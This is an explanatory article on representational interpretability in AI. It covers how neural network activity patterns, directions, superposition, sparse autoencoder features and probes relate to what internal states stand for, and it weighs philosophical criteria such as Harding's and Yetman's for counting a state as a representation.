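# Representational interpretability in AI: how internal symbols and activity patterns stand for things in the world

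## What representational interpretability is

Representational interpretability is the attempt to find out what the internal states of an artificial intelligence (AI) system stand for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes its aim as understanding the internal representations that a system uses. He defines a representation as an internal entity, such as a symbol or a pattern of activity, that stands for something else. The symbol "2" stands for the number two, and certain patterns of activity in a neural network might stand for Paris, cats, or happiness. A pattern that stands for nothing is not a representation in this sense, even if it strongly affects the system's output.

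Whether any pattern in a given network actually stands for Paris is an empirical question. To understand what an answer would look like, one needs to know what is inside such a network.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by way of many small, similar calculations. Each calculation belongs to a unit (also called a neuron, after the brain cells that inspired the design). A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function:

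$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights, $b$ the constant, and $h$ the unit's activity. A common choice of $f$ leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the activity is 0.7. If the pixels are swapped, the total is −0.7, so the activity is 0. Two equally bright pixels also give 0. The unit is active only where the picture gets darker from left to right, which makes it a very small edge detector.

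Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, and each later layer takes the activities of the one before it. The weights are set by training, not by hand. Training typically starts from random weights, measures how far the network's output is from the target, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that an image network trained this way may end up with edge detectors in its early layers and sensitivity to parts of objects in later ones.

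After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activities change with every input. An activity pattern is the list of values that a set of units take at one moment, such as (0.7, 0, 1.3). We can also treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

A language model is a network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, every token's list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention step ($A$) brings in information from earlier tokens. Its feed-forward step ($F$), built from units like the one above, works on each token's list separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

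$$x' = x + A(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x'' = x' + F(x')$$

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The residual stream is a natural place to look for representations because every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back to it.

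Anyone with full access to a model can record all of these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. Chalmers contrasts this access with the human case, where nobody has anything close to a full account of the brain's states.

### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning researchers often call all of these patterns representations, labelled or not. In a 2015 paper that Landau and Keren quote, LeCun and colleagues described deep learning as a stack of modules, each of which turns the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one. In this usage, whatever passes between two layers is automatically a representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) likewise refers to "the vectors that serve as a network's representations", where a vector is a list of numbers.

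*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes several senses in which the term "representation" is used. In the most permissive sense, any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

Using "representation" loosely is useful to engineers because it lets them ask how much information about the input a layer keeps, or how much irrelevant detail it drops, without first settling whether the layer "really" represents anything. The loose sense becomes a problem when the word is supposed to explain something. The philosopher William Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, made this complaint about connectionist models, the neural networks that cognitive scientists build as models of the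 mind. He thought the cause was partly sociological, because the field had come to treat inner representations as a requirement for any theory of cognition, and modellers therefore applied the word to whatever their models happened to contain. Almost anything that the input activates and that plays some part in the processing is now called a representation. The representational theory of mind, he wrote, was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", and he called that outlook utterly vacuous.

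It should be possible to disprove the claim that an ability depends on representations. If every intermediate state is a representation, no experiment on a network could count against that claim. Ramsey thought that people who believe in representations had the most reason to object to this loose use of the term; he was not arguing that representations don't exist. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) applies the same complaint to machine learning, where "language models have representations" is trivially true in the loose sense and worth arguing about only in a stricter one.

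Yetman illustrates the difference between the two senses with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the street layout, but also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, since someone who examined the map closely would become less uncertain about the ink. In the loose sense, the map therefore represents both the streets and the ink. In the standing-for sense, it represents only the streets because, Yetman argues, a driver's turns depend on the street layout in the map and nothing the driver does depends on the ink. He allows that the map could come to represent the ink under very different conditions. For example, a forensic examiner tracing a forged map might use the ink and ignore the streets. Even knowing all the information an object carries is therefore not enough to determine what it stands for. Its use also matters, though philosophers disagree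 about exactly which tests a state must pass.

The same problem arises inside a system. Baker and colleagues discuss edge detectors, cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, and a small element of visual texture. In the loose sense, it plausibly represents all three.

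The loose sense, which defines representation by information alone, also cannot account for error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. This would naturally be described as the visual system misrepresenting where the object is. Yet the system's state depends on the object's position as reliably as before, so it carries the same amount of information. Error is possible if representing something means standing for it. For example, a pattern that stands for cats misrepresents a fox if it becomes active in response to a fox.

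In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) presume that researchers chose the word "representation" because they assume the patterns encode something the network can exploit. That assumption may often be right, but it needs checking case by case. Landau and Keren illustrate the consequences of skipping the check with the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. Huh and colleagues measured whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activity patterns in one model also do so in another. They found that the agreement grows as models get bigger and better, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. That conclusion requires the strict sense of "representation", although the measurement requires only the loose one, because two models can sort their inputs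 alike while it remains open what the patterns in either of them are about. The measured agreement also looks weaker now. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the chance matches that larger models produce, many of the reported effects disappeared, and only more modest, local forms of agreement remained.

### Where it sits among kinds of interpretability

Chalmers defines representational interpretability, in the strict sense, by narrowing the general notion of interpretability in steps. Interpretability in general explains what an AI system is doing in terms a human can understand. He first sets aside explainability, his term for explanations aimed at lay people, such as telling a patient why a system gave a certain diagnosis. The remaining explanations are for theorists and can be quite technical.

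Interpretability can be behavioural or mechanistic. Behavioural interpretability explains a system from its inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the processing between them. For example, a language model might continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A behavioural study might reword the prompt, substitute other landmarks and compare the answers. A mechanistic study might record the activity patterns between prompt and answer, or alter them to see how this affects the answer.

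Within the mechanistic branch, algorithmic interpretability is the study of the procedure a network follows. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are identifiable processes inside a network, such as a chain of attention components that each pass information to the next. Representational interpretability is the study of what the states in that procedure stand for. A researcher might trace the route from prompt to answer in some detail and still not know whether a state along the way stands for the tower, the city, or nothing in particular.

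Chalmers then splits representational interpretability in two. Conceptual interpretability tries to find out which concepts a system is using, such as *cat*, *plus*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Propositional interpretability tries to find out which whole claims, true or false, a system is representing and what stance it takes towards them. Philosophers call such a claim a proposition and the stance a propositional attitude. For example, one can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose for the sake of argument that it will. A list of active concepts doesn't show which propositions a system is representing or its attitudes towards them. *Eiffel Tower* and *Paris* may both be active whether the model is processing the claim that the tower is in Paris or the claim that it isn't. Chalmers's long-range target is a running log of a system's attitudes, with entries like the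 goal of winning a chess game and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win it. He thinks AI safety depends on achieving this.

The words "belief" and "desire" suggest a mind, and whether AI systems have minds is contested. Chalmers therefore offers "model" and "goal" as less loaded counterparts. On his account, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

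The scheme is best treated as provisional. Chalmers calls his paper a rough draft and says that representational interpretability has "at least" two classes. The branches also overlap. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that inferring an agent's probabilities and preferences from its choices alone, as some decision theorists do, is both representational and behavioural.

His labels are also not the usual ones. "Mechanistic interpretability" began, he notes, as a name for the algorithmic work on circuits, and researchers now often use it for any work on a system's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that covers both circuits and methods for decoding activity patterns. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* does use "representational interpretability", applying it to a family of methods that includes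 probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes are small models trained to predict a property of the input from activity patterns. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a pattern as a sum of a few components from a large learned list. A reader who searches only for "representational interpretability" will miss most of the relevant research.

### Carrier and content

Every representation has a carrier and a content. The carrier, which philosophers call the "vehicle", is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The carrier in the symbol "2" is a mark with a certain shape, and the content is a number, which has no shape. Carrier and content can vary independently. "2", "II" and "two" are different carriers with the same content, while the carrier "10" means ten in decimal notation and two in binary. In a neural network,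 the carrier might be the activity of one unit or a pattern of activity across thousands. It occurs in a particular layer and affects later layers. If it represents Paris, its content is the city itself, which is outside the computer.

Williams and colleagues argue that distinguishing a representation's content from its carrier gives researchers two questions to work on. The first is what a network represents. For example, does a language model represent causal facts about the world, or only grammar and which words tend to occur together? The second is when a network uses single units to carry content and when it uses directions, which are fixed lines in the space of activity patterns along which a property can vary. Progress on one question need not bring progress on the other. An experimenter could show that a pattern controls a model's answers about Paris and still not know whether its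 content is the city, the word "Paris", or the role of being the French capital.

Researchers use "feature" both for the carrier of a representation and for its content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things researchers mean by the word, all of them parts of the model that one can intervene on. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) instead defines features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activity encodes, and Yetman also uses the word for what a state represents. It is safer to use "feature" for a separable component of a network's activity and to leave open whether it stands for anything. "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can then mean that some component becomes active when the bridge comes up. Showing that the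 component stands for the bridge requires separate evidence.

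## Symbols, single units and patterns that can carry a representation

In a conventional program, the symbols that carry representations are easy to find because a programmer chose them. A travel-booking program might store 17 for Paris and 18 for Perth. The memory holds each number as a string of zeros and ones, and a table in the code pairs each number with a city. Anyone with the table can tell exactly which city a stored number stands for.

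The shape of these symbols is arbitrary. If the programmer swapped 17 and 18 in the table and in all the stored bookings, the program would behave as before, so we can't infer anything about the content from the shape. The numbers 17 and 18 are adjacent, but the cities they stand for, Paris and Perth, are on different continents. If the program needs distances, someone has to store them separately.

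Hand-written symbols also cover only what somebody thought to write down. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a chess program can be described as wanting to get its queen out early even though no rule or symbol in it states that aim. A language model uses programmer-assigned symbols mainly at its input and output, where software gives each token an arbitrary number. Training produces the carriers of representation in between, without a table listing what each one stands for.

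### One unit for one property

The simplest arrangement training could produce is one unit per property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one unit responds only to the colour red, another only to left-facing curves, and another only to dog snouts. The carrier of each representation would then be a single number that could be read directly. Some real units come close, such as those in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Such clean units seem to be rare in large language models, where many units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

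There is also reason not to expect clean units in every part of a model. In the feed-forward step, the function $f$ acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual units special. No such function acts on each position in the list of numbers that a model looks up for a word. We could scramble every such list with an invertible linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that read the lists, and get a model with the same outputs but different numbers in every position. It therefore makes little sense to ask which position stands for Paris.

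### Properties as directions

Much current work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode properties as directions in the space of activity patterns. If $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are the directions and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ say how strongly each property is present, the activity pattern is

$$h = a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots$$

We read a property by multiplying the pattern by the property's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the sum is exactly the strength $a_i$.

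In a network with two units, the direction for "royal" might be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "female" might be (0.8, −0.6). A negative amount of the "female" direction would then mean "male".

| Word | Royal | Female | Activity pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | −1 | (0.4, 2.2) |
| queen | 2 | 1 | (2.0, 1.0) |
| man | 0 | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| woman | 0 | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |

Neither unit stands for royalty. The first is at 0.4 for "king" and 2.0 for "queen", although both are equally royal. The direction correctly gives 2 for both words: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2 for "king", and 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2 for "queen". Subtracting the pattern for "man" from the pattern for "king" and adding the pattern for "woman" gives (2.0, 1.0), which is the pattern for "queen".

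Representations in real networks are less regular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the example of GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a list of numbers. Researchers reported 75% accuracy on analogies like the one above, but accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

How much this matters depends on the version of the hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, has been refuted by counterexamples. Some recurrent networks, for instance, encode a token's position in nested shells. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support. But Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, since success with one property in one model is little evidence about other properties or models. They want every claim to specify the model, the layer,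 the property and the test data.

Whether a linear probe finds a representation can depend on which property it is trained to detect. Researchers trained a small language model on move sequences from the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read the board from its activity. The model had linear directions for whose piece was on a square relative to the player to move, and probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy. Probes for "black" and "white" were right only 62–75% of the time, which on its own could have been mistaken for evidence against a linear code.

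"Linear" also covers several different claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes separating two classes with a flat boundary from having one fixed direction between them. A flat boundary might separate all the cat pictures from all the dog pictures even though the step from each cat picture to its matching dog picture points a different way. A probe that separates the classes therefore doesn't show that there is a fixed direction between them.

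Even a good direction may represent its concept at only one layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed the direction from false to true statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to lie. After the model had separated true from false, the two directions were at first roughly parallel. In the middle layers the "lying" direction turned away, and by the later layers it pointed almost the opposite way. The direction between left and right turned in the same way when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint. Someone who finds a "truth direction" under honest prompts and applies it to a late layer of a lying model could therefore mistake true statements for false ones and false ones for true.

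### Superposition

A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called "superposition".

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it represented more than two features in the same two dimensions. This only worked because the last step turned negative totals into zero. A purely linear version never kept more features than it had dimensions.

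For example, suppose five features are represented by directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then reading feature 1 gives 1, reading either neighbour gives 0.31, and reading either of the far two gives −0.81. The unwanted readings are the interference. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and turns negative results into zero, feature 1 comes out at 0.69 and the other four at 0. The network has recovered the right feature, somewhat weakened.

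If features 1 and 3 are active together, the scheme fails badly. Their directions nearly cancel, and after the same correction both read 0. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.31. Superposition is worthwhile only when features like 1 and 3 are rarely active together.

In larger spaces the overlaps can be much smaller. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the result that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), exponentially many features can fit even if the network must read each of them linearly. These results concern how much a network could store, not how much any real network does.

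Overlap can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and recover which of 10,000 common words occurred in chunks of Wikipedia text. When they limited its capacity or penalised large weights, it gave related words overlapping directions. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the overlap helps the network recover one when the other is present. Elhage and colleagues had mostly studied features that occur independently, where overlap only adds noise. Because words in real text don't occur independently, an interpreter who removes all the overlap may discard something the network uses.

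### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds far more features than units, looking at individual units won't reveal the features. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. In its main experiment, the activity pattern $x$ comes from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and has 2,304 numbers.

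1. The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list, $z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$, here with 73,728 entries. Each entry says how active one candidate feature is.
2. A sparsity constraint forces nearly all entries of $z$ to be zero. Some designs penalise the total activity. Others, called TopK, keep the $k$ largest entries and delete the rest.
3. The decoder rebuilds the pattern as $\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of a few directions plus a constant.
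4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, which in the penalty version is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt pattern, and the second measures how much feature activity it took to rebuild it. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. The loss doesn't measure what the features mean, but researchers hope that the features that minimize it are the ones the network itself uses.

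At this point the features are identified only by number. To label them, researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. A common way to test the label is to show a language model passages with some tokens marked and have it judge, from the label alone, whether the feature was active on those tokens.

Chalmers describes a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet whose largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers also warns that a feature may not represent what its label describes. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters the user, but one can flatter people without having the concept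 of flattery, so the feature may reflect a habit of the model without representing anything.

Features can also get good label scores when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies got label scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise at the model's input.

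The likely explanation is that even a random network treats the same word similarly each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to one word, and such features are easy to label. But Heap and colleagues found that in the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. So a high label score shows that a feature tracks something describable in the text, but not that training taught the network to represent it.

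Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial patterns built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs each captured about 71% of the variation in the patterns. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some weights fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting point. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. These near-equal results show that the usual scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features. They don't prove that the ordinary autoencoders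 learned nothing, because even the mildest constraint let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning.

The lists are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and found that just 30% of the features recurred in an autoencoder with 131,000 features. They conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activity, but shouldn't be treated as the complete list of features the model "truly" uses. Researchers can also get coarser or finer features from the same model by changing the size of the autoencoder. Williams and colleagues question whether this is a defect, since biologists don't ask whether the cell or the organ is the one correct unit of description. That seems a fair reply about coarse and fine lists, but a weaker one about two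 lists of the same size that mostly disagree. In that case, we would at least like to know which list supports better predictions.

### Weekdays in a circle

Some contents fit badly on a single line. If Monday to Sunday lay in order along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, though they are adjacent days. A circle solves the problem with two directions. Day number $k$ sits at

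$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

and Sunday comes out next to Monday. Engels and colleagues found such a circle in language models, with the seven days in calendar order, and a similar one for the months. Others have reported curved arrangements for numbers.

It is tempting to read the circle as a dial on which every position means something. On that reading, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might stand for Tuesday night. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activity for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the model's activity along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. (In a late layer the change was smoother.)

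They also looked for inputs that would produce activity between two days. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while steering by the same amount along a direction that did track the time of day changed it by an hour or two. In natural text, too, the activity clustered around the seven days. The circle in this model seems to hold seven separate carriers in a meaningful order, and no one has found that the space between them represents anything.

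The model also does not necessarily use the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the same model questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating six steps around a circle of twelve. When the researchers took the activity for the sum from "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The circle for the answer became readable only several layers after the addition.

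Prieto and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle in the word counts of their Wikipedia text, before any network had processed them. Months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages. A network that compresses text could pick up this circular arrangement from these statistics, whether or not it later uses it.

Circles are also a problem for sparse autoencoders, which decompose activity into single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that they tend to cover the weekday circle with many features, each active in one region. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that this kind of tiling can slightly reduce the loss, but it may mean that the autoencoder learns fewer of the rarer features. Someone who reads only the resulting list of features would miss that they form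 a circle.

### Can distributed patterns have the structure of symbols?

Adding directions together loses information that a string of symbols keeps. If a model represents "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" by adding the directions for Greg, Italy, Anna and France, the total is the same as for "Greg lives in France and Anna lives in Italy". Written symbols such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) don't have this problem, because position shows which person lives in which country.

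Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether thinking relies on symbols. According to Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, it works on internal symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine in a sentence. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this explains why certain abilities go together, so that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They argued that a connectionist network whose representations combine in this way is merely one way of building a language of thought, and that a network without such representations can't explain why these abilities go together.

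Some connectionists built networks that generalise in a symbol-like way, and others denied that this gives the network a language of thought. Some also denied that the families of abilities are a law of nature that needs such an explanation. Fodor's side replied to the network builders that showing how a network can implement symbols concedes the point. Chalmers thinks interpreters can proceed without settling the matter, since a system might have goals and a model of the world even if its architecture isn't built around sentence-like symbols.

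Language models now provide evidence that neither side had in the 1980s. Chalmers describes work by Feng and Steinhardt on how a model keeps track of who lives where. The patterns for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in a small part of the activity space. These shared values work like a tag that links the two and distinguishes them from "Anna" and "France". A distributed pattern here serves the same function as position in a formula, and Fodor could fairly have claimed it as an implementation of his view.

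The addition mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found looks symbol-like too. The model uses it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and the researchers could move a sum from one kind of question to another. But the model didn't have the groups of related abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. It answered 92% of the weekday questions correctly when the offset was a week or less, yet it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, which is the same calculation without the names of the days.

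## How a representation is told apart from other internal activity

Units, directions and circles can all represent things, but each can also track something in the input without representing it, as the Toronto map tracked its ink. Philosophers have recently tried to specify what else a state needs to represent something, using criteria that an experimenter with access to a network can check.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

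The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

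One of Harding's examples is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose the language model BERT classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT misclassified the noun "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation is true only if some state in BERT carries information about parts of speech, BERT uses that state to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

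Yetman has four conditions. On his account, an internal state R of a system S represents something, z, if:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** S is able to exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- **Role:** R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient, so a state that meets all four is a representation, but a state that fails one might still be a representation. "Robustly" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. How many changes it has to survive depends on what we want to explain. For instance, BERT often judges that one sentence follows from another simply because it reuses the other's words. This shortcut works on common test sets but fails on one that researchers built to defeat it.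 Yetman accepts that the same state might therefore meet his behaviour condition in one setting and fail it in another.

The two accounts mostly agree, but Harding ties each representation to a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Yetman objects that this explains too little. A map of Toronto, for example, helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any two points in the city. He is right that the concept should explain this more general ability, but an experiment tests particular tasks. Researchers have to support the general claim by repeating the test on other tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did when they moved a sum from a plain addition into a question about months.

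They also disagree about misrepresentation, which Yetman leaves out of his test. He argues that an inaccurate representation can still lead to success, and an accurate one to failure. If a map of Toronto is right only about the highways, a driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. But a driver who consistently holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves, so a test for representations needn't mention misrepresentation.

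This is a good objection to Harding's original claim that, when we explain a network by its representations, misrepresentation is what explains its failure on a particular input. But in a later version of the paper, Harding says only that misrepresentation is one source of failure, and that an incorrect representation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The highway map is compatible with this later version and with the criterion itself, which only requires that the state could be wrong. The map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives on them, and Yetman has to say so to describe the example.

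Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which the experimenter corrects a state and checks whether the output improves, can only find errors that affect the chosen task. In the example, correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't help a driver who never leaves the highway, so the test would miss those errors.

Yetman adds that knowledge surely represents, even though it can't be false. But the belief behind a person's knowledge could usually have been false if the world had been different, and then we wouldn't have called it knowledge. Similarly, an activity pattern might always be right in practice and still be capable of being wrong.

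*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes. That claim is more plausible for beliefs, because anything that counts as a belief can already be true or false. Yetman's four conditions cover much simpler states and don't settle when such a state is wrong. A unit that responds to cats and to some foxes could meet all four conditions both for "cat" and for "cat or fox of that kind". Its response to a fox is an error only if the unit stands for cats, and choosing between these contents requires a theory of content. It therefore seems better to keep Harding's criterion, as a reminder that the other tests haven't established what would count as a mistake.

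### Measuring information

Both accounts measure information as mutual information, which is how much less uncertain we become about one variable when we learn another. If R is the state and Z the property,

$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R\mid Z)$$

$H(R)$ is the entropy of R, the average surprise at finding out its value. $H(R \mid Z)$ is the average surprise that remains once we know Z. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

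Suppose we show a network 50 pictures of cats and 50 pictures of other things. One unit is active for 45 of the cat pictures and 5 of the others. It is active for half of all the pictures, so $H(R) = 1$ bit. If we know that a picture shows a cat, the unit is active with probability 0.9, and the remaining entropy is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If we know that the picture doesn't show a cat, the probability that the unit is active is 0.1, and the remaining entropy is again 0.47 bits. The unit therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about whether the picture shows a cat. A perfect cat detector would carry 1 bit, as would a unit active for everything except cats. A unit active for 25 pictures of each kind would carry none.

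This measure allows for errors, since the unit carries 0.53 bits even though it is active for five pictures without a cat. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes a stricter notion of information to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state carries the information that a cat is present only if a cat is present. If representing something always meant carrying this kind of information, no state could misrepresent anything.

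Mutual information is symmetric. We learn exactly as much about the unit from the picture's label as about the label from the unit. Representation isn't symmetric, because a pattern may stand for cats without cats standing for the pattern. Yetman relies on his other conditions to break the symmetry.

### What a probe can show

If a single unit is either active or inactive, researchers can count how often it is active for each kind of input. A layer with thousands of continuous values almost never produces exactly the same pattern twice, so researchers instead train a probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the layer's activity. Yetman gives the example of a translation network whose first layer might carry information about whether the input is English or French.

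1. The researchers run the network on many sentences whose language they know and record the layer's activity pattern $h$ for each.
2. They train the probe on some of these patterns. A linear probe multiplies the pattern by a table of weights $W$ to get a score for each language, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities: $p = \text{softmax}(Wh)$. Training adjusts $W$ so that the correct language gets a higher probability. The weights of the translation network itself don't change.
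3. They test the probe on patterns from sentences that it hasn't seen.

The result puts a lower limit on the information in the layer. If the probe's average loss is $L$ bits, where the loss on one input is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, then

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

In the cat example, a probe that reads only the one unit might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 when the unit is active and 0.1 when it isn't. Its average loss is 0.47 bits, so it recovers the full 0.53 bits of information. A badly trained probe that gave 0.7 and 0.3 would have a loss of 0.64 bits and would guarantee only 0.36 bits of information, making the layer look less informative than it is.

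A probe's success doesn't by itself show that a layer represents the property the probe finds. A network calculates each layer from the input, so a layer can't contain more information about the input's properties than the input did. It may contain nearly as much, since Harding cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that activity patterns preserve the input relatively well. If so, a sufficiently powerful probe can find almost any property in almost any layer by working it out from the preserved information. For example, a photograph's pixels contain all the information in the photograph about whether it shows a cat. If we train a large probe on the pixels and it finds the cats, we've built a cat recogniser without showing that the pixels represent cats.

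Researchers usually prefer weak probes, especially linear ones. A unit in a later layer also calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear probe can read a property, the network could in principle read it too. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which an adult can follow any clues that a child can. He takes a linear probe's success as evidence that the information is exploitable as well as present. But this is only evidence that the network could read the property, not that it does. A weak probe's failure shows even less, because the network may be able to read properties that the probe can't, as with the failed linear probes for "black" and "white" in Othello.

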